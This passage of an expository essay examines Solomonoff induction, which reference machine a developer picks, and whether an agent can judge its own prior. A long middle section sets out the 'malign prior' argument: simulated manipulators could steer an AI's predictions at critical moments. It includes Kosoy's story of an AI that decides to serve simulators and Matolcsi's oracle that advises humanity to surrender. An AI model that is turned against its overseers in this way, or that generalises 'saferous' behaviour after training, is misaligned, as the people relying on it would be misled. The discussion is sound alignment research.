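The right-hand side gives a large weight to the machine behind ξ′ and, through c, some weight to every other machine. It is therefore a hyperprior over all universal machines, and it makes exactly the same predictions as ξ.

A developer who replaces a machine with a hyperprior has therefore chosen another machine. Young states that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine, and that updating the hyperprior is equivalent to switching machines. Adding a prior over hyperpriors would not help either, because the result would again be an average of averages.

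In the first stream of the example, 1,000 zeros do not change the weights on A and B, so the forecast for step 1,001 depends entirely on the hyperprior. The data can correct the hyperprior only after a step where the machines' predictions differ.

A hyperprior is still a useful hedge. A developer who is undecided among ten programming languages can give each a weight of 1/10, and the agent will lose at most about 3.3 bits compared with the best of them. Young adds that if some class of natural machines has special merits for induction, its definition cannot allow arbitrary weights over all universal machines, because the class would then yield every universal prior.

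### Replacing simplicity with accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues stop looking for an absolute measure of simplicity. They point out that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code, because one can always give the most probable strings the shortest names. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they instead measure how accessible a method is to a particular learner by the length of the shortest instruction that leads the learner to it. To reach the text of *Hamlet*, a learner with no background information may need a compressed copy of the play. A learner with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and one who has memorised the play needs only the title.

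They call the totality of the information a learner possesses its information vantage point. Formally, it consists of a universal machine U and a store of data q that U can consult while it runs. The oracle predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's prior with access to this store:

M^q(x) = the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its program is random and it can consult q

A larger store of information isn't always more useful. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be as complex as the book itself, so having the library doesn't make any text more accessible.

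Their main result, Theorem 3, compares the oracle predictor with any rival. Let p be the rival's complete code, including any data built into it, and let L be total log loss. To measure how much p reveals about the data x, they ask how many bits of loss the oracle predictor would save if p were added to its store:

I(p : x) = log M^(p,q)(x) − log M^q(x)

M^(p,q) is the predictor with access to both p and q. The theorem is then

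L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x) + constant

The constant depends only on U. The proof uses the fact that a universal predictor with p in its store can run the rival's code. Adding p to the oracle predictor's store would therefore bring its loss down to the rival's, to within a constant, so the rival's lead cannot be much larger than the reduction in loss from adding p.

For example, suppose a rival has the results of the next 1,000 coin tosses built into its code. It beats the oracle predictor by about 1,000 bits, and its code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data. If its code instead contains 1,000 random bits unrelated to the data, the classical bound still allows a lead of more than 1,000 bits, because the program is long. Theorem 3 doesn't count those bits, so its limit is much tighter.

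Another theorem limits what can be gained by trying to invent a better predictor. Suppose a program of r bits, with access to the store and to random numbers, writes the code for a rival to M^q. On average, that code will contain at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k), which is about one in a thousand for ten bits. A short program is therefore very unlikely to produce a predictor that does much better than M^q.

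### Who sets the vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system doesn't choose its own vantage point, because the engineer who builds the system effectively determines it. The engineer's own vantage point also came from outside her. She can give the system everything she knows, but she cannot create new information about the data it will receive.

They also acknowledge that for a finite store, their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine with the store built in. The choice of machine has become a choice of U and q. For U, they suggest that everyone could agree on a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because it stands out. This could be a machine that is easy to realise physically and keeps the constants in their theorems small. People could then put their preferred languages and own information in their stores.

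Agreement would make different agents' priors easier to compare, but it would not make the shared machine the right choice. If everyone agreed on machine B, they would all expect the switch after step 1,000, and Theorem 3 would still hold. Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that people would not agree on B, because nothing in physics or existing software makes it more accessible than A. That is plausible, but then the engineer prefers A because of something they know about the world, not because of a mathematical result.

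Ebtekar and colleagues' best answer is that they do not need to show that the oracle predictor will be accurate. They accept the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learner beats chance across all possible worlds. Older defences of Solomonoff induction often assume that a fairly simple process generates the data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this weak, because a learner's background information does not limit how complicated the world is. It does limit which other predictors the learner could have used, so even if M^q predicts badly, no accessible alternative would have done substantially better.

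This justifies the choice of machine without assuming that the world is simple. The justification is relative, which is the only kind that the subjectivist Bayesians Sterkenburg describes think possible. It makes the choice depend on what the engineer knows, which she can act on. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds by the presence of water in the background. If the oracle predictor would make the same mistake from the same data, a better algorithm will not help, and the engineer should work out what she knows that the system doesn't and give it that information.

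The justification does not extend to single forecasts, however, because the vantage point also determines what counts as information. Suppose a rival always predicts 0 on a long stream of zeros. The rival's code may hold up to about 20 bits of information about the stream from A's vantage point, and up to about 40 from B's. If an agent on B confidently predicts a 1 at step 1,001 and is wrong, the error does not violate Theorem 3, because the rival's success counts as inside knowledge from B's vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the training of AI systems. Suppose "saferous" means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, and the condition holds throughout training but not afterwards. Training on safe responses is then also training on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues hope that future work on algorithmic information will help with this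 problem.

The engineer also has to decide whether to put the agent's background information in front of the new data or supply it as a separate input. Rathmanner and Hutter regarded the two as nearly equivalent, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that they can lead to very different predictions. If the sequence starts with a long run of zeros, the probability that the next bit is a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer. If the same zeros are supplied separately and the agent starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 never falls below a fixed positive level, however many zeros there are. Starting a new sequence for each episode protects the agent against large losses in that episode, while treating all episodes as one sequence gives a better limit on its total loss.

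Finally, Theorem 3 applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. Suppose an agent must commit to 0 or 1 at each step and loses a point for every mistake. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which an agent using M^q is wrong every time, although either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Both rules are far too simple to contain much information about the sequence, so the bound fails. The sequence is not computable, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally. They think a weaker bound may hold for other kinds of loss but have not proved one. The theorem also takes the data as given, whereas an agent's actions affect the data it receives, so the bound does not protect against a dogmatic prior.

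## Why a universal prior might give weight to deliberate manipulators

A dogmatic prior depends on someone building an odd reference machine, but in a 2016 blog post the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may be dangerous even on an ordinary one. He suggested that some of the shortest programs that fit an agent's data may contain agents of their own, who reproduce the data to mislead whoever relies on the predictions. Researchers call a prior malign if it gives substantial weight to such hypotheses.

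### The argument step by step

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Simple laws can have complicated results, and a universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time.
2. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve and eventually control much of their surroundings.
3. Some of these agents discover that their universe has simple laws, so that programs simulating it carry weight in universal priors. They may care about what happens in other universes, where someone might be using such a prior to make decisions.
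4. They work out what data this user will have seen, and write the same data at a place in their own universe from which a short program could read it.
5. At a moment of their choosing they write something else, picked to make the user act as they wish.

A program that simulates the manipulators' universe and prints what they write fits all the user's data until they start manipulating the output. If this program is about as short as the shortest one that describes the user's surroundings directly, the two have similar weights, and the manipulators influence the user's predictions when it matters most to them.

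A program's output channel is the place from which it reads its output. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control this program's predictions by moving iron, but its description is too long for the prior to give it much weight, so manipulators would look for channels with short descriptions.

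Xu also explains why the shortest program might take such a strange route. He imagines a programming language that requires programmers to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in this language is to put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks and add the command that runs it. Nearly every short program therefore runs as Python and doesn't benefit from any safety features that the new language has and Python lacks.

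Similarly, a short program for making a prediction may simulate another universe. To predict what someone will type next, a program could simulate that person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. The universe may have a shorter description than the Earth because it started in a simpler state, but the program then needs many bits to find the right person. Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe is simple enough, and its inhabitants put the simulated typing somewhere easy to read, this program may be the shortest of the four.

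Xu roughly estimates the lengths involved using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the smallest, which he counts as about 4 bytes of information, and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an output channel. He settles on a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents in it. By comparison, he thinks the observations of someone about to make an important decision with a universal prior would contain at least a million bytes.

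These estimates support the first premise better than the conclusion. Xu is guessing that an 8-byte pattern can give rise to intelligent life. The million bytes show that the user's data are complicated, but every hypothesis has to account for those data. The argument therefore depends on the difference in total length between the hypothesis with manipulators and the one without.

### Comparing the two hypotheses by length

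Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Dai assumes that the user's universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws and differ only in how they start. The lengths are then:

- direct hypothesis = laws + start of the user's universe + location of the user
- manipulators' hypothesis = laws + start of the simulators' universe + location of the simulation

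The simulators' technology and plans add nothing to the second sum, because they develop as the universe runs. Dai concludes that the two lengths are about equal, and that simulated users would outweigh real ones if advanced civilisations often run many such simulations. (A trillion simulations don't automatically carry a trillion times the weight of one, since a program that picks one of them by number needs about 40 bits to do so.)

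Wyeth adds that the simulators' hypothesis must also specify when they intervene. He originally rejected the argument because he thought both hypotheses needed the same number of bits to locate the user. He now accepts that the simulators' hypothesis needs fewer. Under a universal prior, observations could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs bits to specify that they come from a thinking being's sensors. Simulators who want to influence decisions would only consider thinking beings.

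Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits a given group of manipulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. The manipulators would save about 30 to 40 bits by ignoring all other universes and decisions.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

| Part of the description | Real physics | Rival physics with manipulators |
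|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Location of the sensor | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Moment of departure | none | 20 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 670 bits |
| Total on a second reference machine | 700 bits | 720 bits |

On the first machine, the rival is 30 bits shorter, so its prior probability is 2^30 (about a billion) times higher. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well until their predictions diverge, so the odds stay the same until then.

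The second machine is the same except that it needs 50 more bits to describe the rival's physics. It favours real physics by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Fifty bits is a small difference between machines, far less than the length of a typical interpreter. Neth describes dependence on a machine as a problem for the prior, and it is therefore a problem for this argument too. Whether a universal prior is malign depends on which machine the developer chooses. Xu points out that manipulators would seek out users whose machines give the manipulators' universe a short description, so a developer can't assume that the chosen machine will match that universe only as well as an average machine would.

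Even on the first machine, the agent may not be nearly certain of the departure. Suppose the 20 bits pick out one of about a million equally likely moments. The rival hypothesis then has about a million versions, one for each moment, and all but one of them predict that nothing unusual will happen now. As long as most of these versions still fit the data, the agent assigns a departure now a probability of only about one in a million. If the manipulators concentrate on a moment that takes 2 bits to describe, the probability rises to about one in four. The danger is therefore greatest at moments that stand out, such as a decision that obviously matters more than any before it.

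Wyeth argues that such moments eventually become rare, because there are only so many short descriptions. An agent that passes many of them without seeing any intervention should gradually conclude that it is not in this kind of simulation. Dai had argued that simulators could maintain their weight by abandoning each simulation after its intervention and starting another from an untouched copy. Wyeth thinks the agent would still learn eventually, but so slowly that fear of intervention might affect its behaviour for many years.

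### Whether manipulators could control the output

Xu considers the objection that a predictor which is accurate at first and misleading later must be more complicated than one that is always accurate. He replies that nobody has to write the change into the program. The simulated agents choose it themselves, because they gain influence by predicting accurately and can use it only by predicting inaccurately. The reply is sound, but the change still lowers the hypothesis's prior weight. If only one in a thousand such civilisations would attempt it, the reduction is about 10 bits.

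A more serious objection is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe would never find out which part of their world the program prints, or whether it prints a 1 or a 0 for a given state. The program's rules for printing are separate from the rules of the universe it simulates, and printing has no effect inside that universe. The inhabitants could put up a huge beacon and have no evidence that it affects the output. If they act on a guess, the hypothesis must be given less weight to account for the chance that they guess wrong, and sensible agents might not bother.

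Defenders answer that an ordinary camera is just as unlikely to be the output channel. A program that prints one camera's readings needs a long rule for finding the camera and decoding its memory, and whoever built the camera was not trying to make that rule short. Manipulators could study which rules are short and write to many of the corresponding places at once. Xu reports a similar reply from Christiano about timing. In the Game of Life, the simplest channels start at the first step, long before any agents exist, but a program that predicts a person's typing also has to start late. The manipulators' channel only has to be simpler than the one in the direct hypothesis. These replies make it plausible that manipulators could have an advantage, but they don't establish that the advantage is large enough to offset the added complexity of specifying another universe.

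Critics also question whether manipulators are necessary. If restricting attention to important decisions saves 40 bits, a program could apply that restriction directly and then predict without manipulating anyone. Christiano answers that such a program has to contain a description of the universal prior, which may take more bits than the laws of a simple universe where agents eventually work out the prior for themselves. The critics reply that the agents' universe must also be rich enough to support that computation, so describing it may take just as many extra bits. Nobody has measured either length, and the disagreement is about perhaps a few dozen bits.

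Simulating other universes would also take enormous computing power, which manipulators could use for something else. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is very large. Groups with different aims might cancel each other out, but Xu expects the simplest universe to dominate under any particular prior, since weight falls exponentially with description length. A hundred equally simple groups could also in effect hold a lottery, with each acting in 1% of cases, though they would have to cooperate without ever communicating.

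### Agents inside the prior they want to influence

Another objection is that the simulated agents can't simulate anyone who uses the exact universal prior, because they live inside a program and no program can compute that prior. They can only simulate users of computable approximations. A practical approximation favours fast programs or excludes slow ones, and a program that simulates an entire universe before it prints anything useful is very slow. So although the agents can influence the exact prior, their universe has little or no weight in the fast approximations whose users they can simulate.

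Simulating the user would also be circular for the simulators, because the user's predictor runs the program that contains them. Their simulated copies would run inside several layers of other computation and so lag far behind the originals. The originals would see only their own past in the simulation, and couldn't use it to find out what they should write next.

Defenders reply that the simulators need only a general understanding of the prior. Chess programs choose good moves by predicting an opponent's moves, including how the opponent predicts theirs, with cruder models at each deeper level. Simulators could likewise reason about which universes are simple, which agents are likely to evolve in them and what kinds of predictor those agents would build.

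It is unclear whether this works when the approximations are nested without limit. If the simulators use a rough model of a user, who uses a rough model of the simulators, small errors might shrink at each level or grow until the prediction is worthless. A reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee use in their proof, guarantees that some consistent set of probabilities exists. But if the simulators would do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer may be fifty-fifty, which is useless to them. In other cases, several answers may be consistent, and the simulators would have no control over which one the oracle gives.

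The discussion below Wyeth's post considers earlier approximations, which cut off programs by length and running time. One participant prefers to think about these versions because they keep a regret bound and are easier to analyse. Another objects that a realistic time limit would also exclude an exact simulation of our universe. Only efficient shortcuts would remain, and some of these might be predictors with goals of their own. A time limit therefore removes the cosmic version of the argument but leaves open whether a short, fast program could behave the same way. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also expresses doubt that penalising slow programs in the prior would be enough.

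### What the regret bound rules out

Solomonoff's guarantees limit how often manipulators can succeed. In the invented example, real physics takes 700 bits on the first machine, so an agent with the exact prior can lose at most 700 bits more than a predictor that knew the real physics from the start. If the agent were a billion to one in favour of a departure from real physics that didn't happen, it would lose about 30 bits, so it could make at most 23 such mistakes, however long it ran. Manipulators lose weight each time they mislead the user, so they can't do it indefinitely.

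This protects a user who makes many small decisions and can check the results. It gives little protection if one decision is irreversible, since the manipulators need only one of the 23 mistakes and can choose when it happens. They could also lie only about things the user never observes, such as the result of an action not taken. The guarantee may fail once the agent acts on its predictions, because the data then depend on what the agent does. Training the agent on large amounts of data before consulting it helps only if the data include the kinds of question manipulators would want to mislead it about.

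### Whether it matters in practice

*Malign Prior Arguments* (abramdemski, 2026) lists ten main posts in this debate. In the title of one of them, Charlie Steiner (2022) grants that the prior is malign but adds, "It's not a big deal." Several people who take the argument seriously reach similar conclusions. Xu thinks the problem may be irrelevant to the real world because the prior is so hard to compute, although he notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same reasoning to the implicit priors of neural networks. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

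Another reason to expect little trouble from real systems is that the argument requires the agent to run a hypothesis containing minds far more capable than the agent itself. A developer would make better use of that computing power by applying it directly to the problem than by running such a hypothesis just to get a prediction.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disagrees. In a review below Xu's post, she argues that the agent doesn't need to run the simulators. It could infer that they probably exist and work out what they would want, just as people reason about stars they can't simulate atom by atom. She therefore expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions: it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, and it can reason about which kinds of universe produce simulators. On this view, the problem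 doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff's theory, including its unlimited running time.

### An agent that stands outside its world

Kosoy attributes the problem to the second of her conditions, which she calls cartesianism, after René Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A cartesian agent treats its observations as a stream that arrives from outside, and looks for the shortest explanation of it. A theory of physics doesn't explain the stream without what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which connect the state of the world to what the agent sees. In the table, the bridge rules are the 300 bits that locate the sensor.

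She illustrates this with a story. Wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world from monsters. The being soon understands the world's laws, but it can't explain why it sees the world through its own eyes rather than a milkmaid's. It then realises that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate this situation from its point of view and record the result where it is easy to read. The simulation explains nothing new about the laws of the wizards' world, but it explains the being's viewpoint in far fewer bits, so the being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

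One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this sort, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help whenever its reasons for acting conflicted. Kosoy replied that an AI which stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. If the developer let it tolerate small conflicts, it would act on the simulators' hypothesis, because a cartesian agent considers that hypothesis astronomically more probable than real physics. With the figures in the table, real physics has a probability of about one in a billion, so a rule that ignored possibilities below one in a million would discard the correct hypothesis.

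Wyeth changed his mind for a closely related reason. He had thought that reasoning with the universal prior is correct, so if it gives significant weight to simulators, we should too. But the prior does not include the assumption that something inside the world is computing it. Nothing could be, since the prior covers only computable universes and no computer in them could calculate it. People know that any reasoner they build is a physical object, made by someone for a purpose. Under a universal prior, it is improbable that the data come from a robot's sensors, and hypotheses that make this more probable gain weight. Wyeth compares this to arguing for God on the grounds that a conscious being is so much less likely than a rock that some other conscious being must have intended it.

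The table shows how much this might matter. Suppose a developer is confident that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker, and can build this into the prior. The real-physics hypothesis then no longer needs extra bits to specify something that the manipulator hypothesis already implies. If the number of bits needed to locate the sensor falls to 200 under both hypotheses, real physics takes 600 bits in total and the manipulator hypothesis takes 670, so the prior favours real physics by a factor of 2^70. The manipulators' advantage came entirely from treating the agent as something outside the world.

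But such knowledge is difficult to build into a prior in general, because the developer would need a formal definition of a decision-maker that applies under unfamiliar physics. The manipulators might also keep some advantage by aiming at a narrower target, such as decision-makers that use this particular reference machine.

### The same worry without Solomonoff

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without programs or description lengths. He imagines an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether the human president will be satisfied in ten years if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in.

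By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the oracle calculates that this moment is very important and that a short simulation of it would take little computation, so there may be millions of simulated copies of it for every real one. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation made to influence real oracles. If civilisations like the aliens are more common than civilisations like ours, the simulators probably favour the aliens, and would show a satisfied president only to an oracle that advised surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will satisfy the president, and humanity surrenders.

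The Solomonoff version weights simulations instead of counting them. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many real and simulated copies of the moment, so counting them gives no answer, but a universal prior can weight them by description length. A single simulation can then outweigh the real event if its description is short enough. Matolcsi thinks this version may be more technically correct but has distracted people from the main point.

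Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in the use of the oracle. The first is to overlook that its probabilities may differ from those of the people it advises. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens can object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an oracle, but the oracle may believe that the farmer is not really there. The second mistake, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. As an invented example, suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, and the decision affects one planet in a simulation and a trillion in reality. The real case then has a probability of about one in a million but contributes a million times as much to the expected result as all the simulations combined. Someone who cares about the total effect should therefore act as if the situation were real.

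### A mistaken prior or a mistaken use of it

Wyeth thinks the prior is mistaken, because it gives simulators extra weight for explaining something that a reasoner inside the world should already expect. If so, the developer should correct the prior. Alternatively, the prior may be right, and someone in the agent's position really is likely to be in a simulation. If so, the agent's predictions are accurate on average, and an agent with a "corrected" prior would predict worse. People should then correct how they use the predictions, as in Matolcsi's example.

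A prior could correctly give simulators some weight and still give them a billion times too much. A developer can't work out the right weight from the user's data, at least before a departure, because every surviving version of the manipulators' hypothesis fits those data perfectly. The developer has to choose the weight on other grounds.

The second diagnosis also doesn't make the agent safe by itself. Matolcsi's remedy works for an agent that knows what it values. But an agent that has to learn its goals by observing people relies on predictions about them, and simulators could corrupt those predictions. Participants in the discussion of Wyeth's post disagree about whether a better decision theory (a rule for turning beliefs into choices) would help. Some suggest that an agent could adopt a policy of ignoring simulators who try to influence it, which would remove their reason to try. Others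 answer that the agent has to rely on its model of the world even to recognise such a situation, and that model comes from the prior.

### From an argument to a theorem

The argument is entirely theoretical. Nobody can run a universal prior and look for manipulators in it, and the bit counts in the debate are guesses. Wyeth concludes only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He lists several conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet:

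- Its laws must be simple to compute.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without instructions in the program, since a program that defined intelligence could point to the user directly and omit the simulators.
- This must happen fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error.
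- They must have enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with the inhabitants of similar universes, whom they can't observe.

The user's universe must also be computable and preferably simple, and the user must be able to reason about the simulators well enough to be influenced by them. Xu would dispute the condition about timing, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. But most of these conditions are independent, and the hypothesis loses weight for each one that is unlikely to hold.

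Wyeth's post is the most recent on abramdemski's list, which he last updated in February 2026 and which has no posts from that year. Kosoy explicitly left the formal analysis for later. She thinks it requires a theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include an exact description of the world, and proposes infra-Bayesianism, which she helped to develop. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) describes infra-Bayesianism as a way to combine imprecise probabilities, which give a range instead of a single number, with a rule for updating and making decisions over time.

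A formal version of the argument would have to fix the reference machine and specify what the user computes, including any limit on running time. It would need a definition that distinguishes a manipulating program from one that merely predicts badly at a late step. It would also have to show that the simulated agents could learn enough about the user's predictor, despite being part of what it predicts, to choose an output that serves their aims. Finally, it would have to compare the total weight of the manipulating programs with that of the programs that describe the user's world directly. Someone could prove that a manipulating program is short by writing it down. But no general method can prove that a given program is the shortest direct description of the user's world, so the weight of the direct descriptions may be harder to settle.

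## Whether an agent can assess its own prior

An agent can't learn from its data that its prior gives manipulators far too much weight. It might examine the prior directly, but it would have to judge it using probabilities that come from the prior itself.

### What updating leaves alone

For two hypotheses g and h, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

P(g | D) / P(h | D) = [P(g) / P(h)] · [P(D | g) / P(D | h)]

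The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and data affect only the second factor. Take the agent that started 20 bits against the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 10,000 tosses of that coin, the evidence in its favour amounts to about 290 bits, so the agent is nearly certain of the truth. The evidence has outweighed the 20 bits, but they are still in the calculation as the developer set them. If the developer set P(g) to zero, no evidence can outweigh that.

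The agent may have hypotheses about the prior itself, such as "my developer chose these weights carelessly". But the developer also supplied the starting weight of each of these hypotheses, and would supply the weights in a hyperprior too.

### Why each agent expects its own prior to do best

Suppose an agent with prior p considers switching to another prior, q. It can estimate what the switch would cost by averaging the extra log loss over all possible data x, using its own probabilities:

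expected extra loss = Σ p(x) · [−log q(x)] − Σ p(x) · [−log p(x)] = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) gives

Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)) ≥ Σ p(x) · (1 − q(x)/p(x)) ≥ 1 − 1 = 0

where the sums run over the data to which p gives positive probability. The extra loss is zero only if q and p are the same. So every agent expects to do worse with any other prior than with its own.

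For example, one agent gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every toss of a coin, and another gives it 0.5. Their expected losses, in bits per toss, are:

| | Expected loss of the 0.7 forecast | Expected loss of the 0.5 forecast | Expected cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the agent that gives 0.7 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| According to the agent that gives 0.5 | 1.126 | 1.000 | 0.126 |

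The agents agree on how to score forecasts, and they could also agree that the 0.7 forecast scores better if heads come up more than about 60.3% of the time. But they disagree about whether heads will come up that often, and each judges the other by its own answer.

The same is true of agents that learn, because x can be a whole history. In the example with the switch after 1,000 steps, the agents on machines A and B each expect the other to lose about 20 bits more than they do themselves. Waiting for data doesn't help either, because the same proof applies to the posterior and the data still to come.

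Universal priors allow one small exception. The proof assumes that p's probabilities sum to one, but M's can sum to less because a program may stop printing. On the toy machine described earlier, the next bit was 1 with probability 5/6 and 0 with probability zero. An agent that knows another bit is coming can rescale these probabilities to 1 and 0, which reduces its loss by 0.26 bits. Rescaling never increases the loss on any sequence, so every agent should approve of it, but it leaves the odds of a 1 against a 0 unchanged at each step.

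### Immodest methods

The result also depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The agent that gives heads a probability of 0.7 expects an average penalty of 0.42 if it announces 0.7, but only 0.30 if it announces 1. By that measure, it should hand over its forecasting to a forecaster that is always certain of heads.

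The philosopher David Lewis studied this kind of self-assessment in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate, and he applied the idea to Carnap's family of inductive methods. When each observation is either 0 or 1, a method in this family gives a probability of (r + λ/2)/(n + λ) that the next observation is 1, where r is the number of 1s among the first n observations. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns. Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2.

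Under a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, Lewis found that exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method, which seemed to offer a way of choosing a prior without outside help. But that value is sometimes 0. A method with λ = 0 sets the probability of heads equal to the observed frequency, so after a single head it gives probability 1 to heads on the next toss. Lewis concluded that something was wrong with the assumptions, perhaps the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman then proposed ignoring how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so the test can't be used to choose among them.

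Lewis wrote that immodesty "is too easy to come by" to be a reason for trusting a method, but he thought its absence was a good reason for distrust. He compared a method that recommends a rival to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine as the best buy and itself as unacceptable. Anyone who trusted the magazine would have to stop reading it. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he therefore describes immodesty as a condition of stable trust. An agent would find a real fault in its prior if the prior recommended a rival, but under log loss every coherent prior, including the dogmatic one, recommends itself.

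### Certain of being well calibrated

A track record seems to offer a more independent check. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. An agent can keep a record of how its own forecasts turned out, and might learn from it that its prior is bad.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent agent must expect its own forecasts to be well calibrated. The agent forecasts one event a day and learns each outcome before the next forecast. Someone picks a test set of days by any rule that decides whether to include each day using only information available the day before. If the test set is infinite, the difference between the average forecast on those days and the proportion of the forecast events that occur tends to zero, with probability one *according to the agent's own distribution*.

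The proof uses the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast on each selected day. The agent expects this difference to be zero on average, given everything it knows, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dividing the nth difference by n gives terms whose variances total at most π²/24, or about 0.41, so the sum of these terms converges with probability one. By a standard lemma, the average of the original differences then goes to zero.

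Laplace's rule shows how little this guarantees. It gives the forecasts of an agent that believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. On its diagonal sequence, 101010…, its forecasts stay near one half, which matches the overall frequency. Dawid suggests testing this agent on only the steps that follow a 1. The first 1,000 bits contain 500 such steps. At each one, the agent gave a 1 slightly more than an even chance, but the bit was always 0. At the start, the agent was certain that no such mismatch would last forever. Yet it will still give a 1 about an even chance at the next such step, because its prior contains no hypothesis in which the order of the bits matters.

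Dawid points out that a coherent agent can't recalibrate its own forecasts. Suppose its 30% forecasts have come true 20% of the time. When it arrives at a new forecast of 30%, it has already taken those results into account. To announce 20% instead, it would have to hold two different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence.

Coherence requires the agent to give probability zero to being permanently miscalibrated, even though poor calibration does happen. This conflicts with a principle some Bayesians accept, which Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule and which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might realistically happen. Dawid wrote that the conflict shook his confidence that coherence applies everywhere.

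Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, did not find the result unreasonable. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent. He also argued that the agent's distribution already contains its response to every possible record, so the agent has no reason to change anything when one of those records occurs. If the agent had given weight to the hypothesis that its 30% forecasts come true too rarely, a run of such failures would have strengthened that hypothesis and lowered the forecasts by ordinary updating. On this view, recalibration adds something only when the prior left out the kind of error that is happening. A coherent agent can't identify that case, which is the one that matters here.

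Dawid asked whether any distribution could be immune to miscalibration, and doubted it. Oakes (1985) showed that none could, using a construction that resembles Putnam's. For any forecasting rule, let the chance of rain be x + 1/2 when the rule's forecast x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is larger. The chance of rain is then 80% on days with a 30% forecast and 10% on days with a 90% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given.

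Dawid also noted that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users would rely on it while it seemed to work, and alter or discard it if its record was bad. A developer can treat an AI agent the same way. The developer then judges the agent's prior by standards other than the agent's own, and Dawid admitted that he saw no clear principles for deciding when to reject a distribution.

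### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013) sharpened the complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His agent sees an infinite sequence of bits, one at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence has some property, such as eventually repeating the same bit forever. No finite amount of data can settle this, since any finite string has continuations of both kinds. To succeed, the agent only needs its probability for the property to eventually stay above one half if the sequence has the property, and below one half if it doesn't. Its failure set is the set of sequences on which it doesn't succeed.

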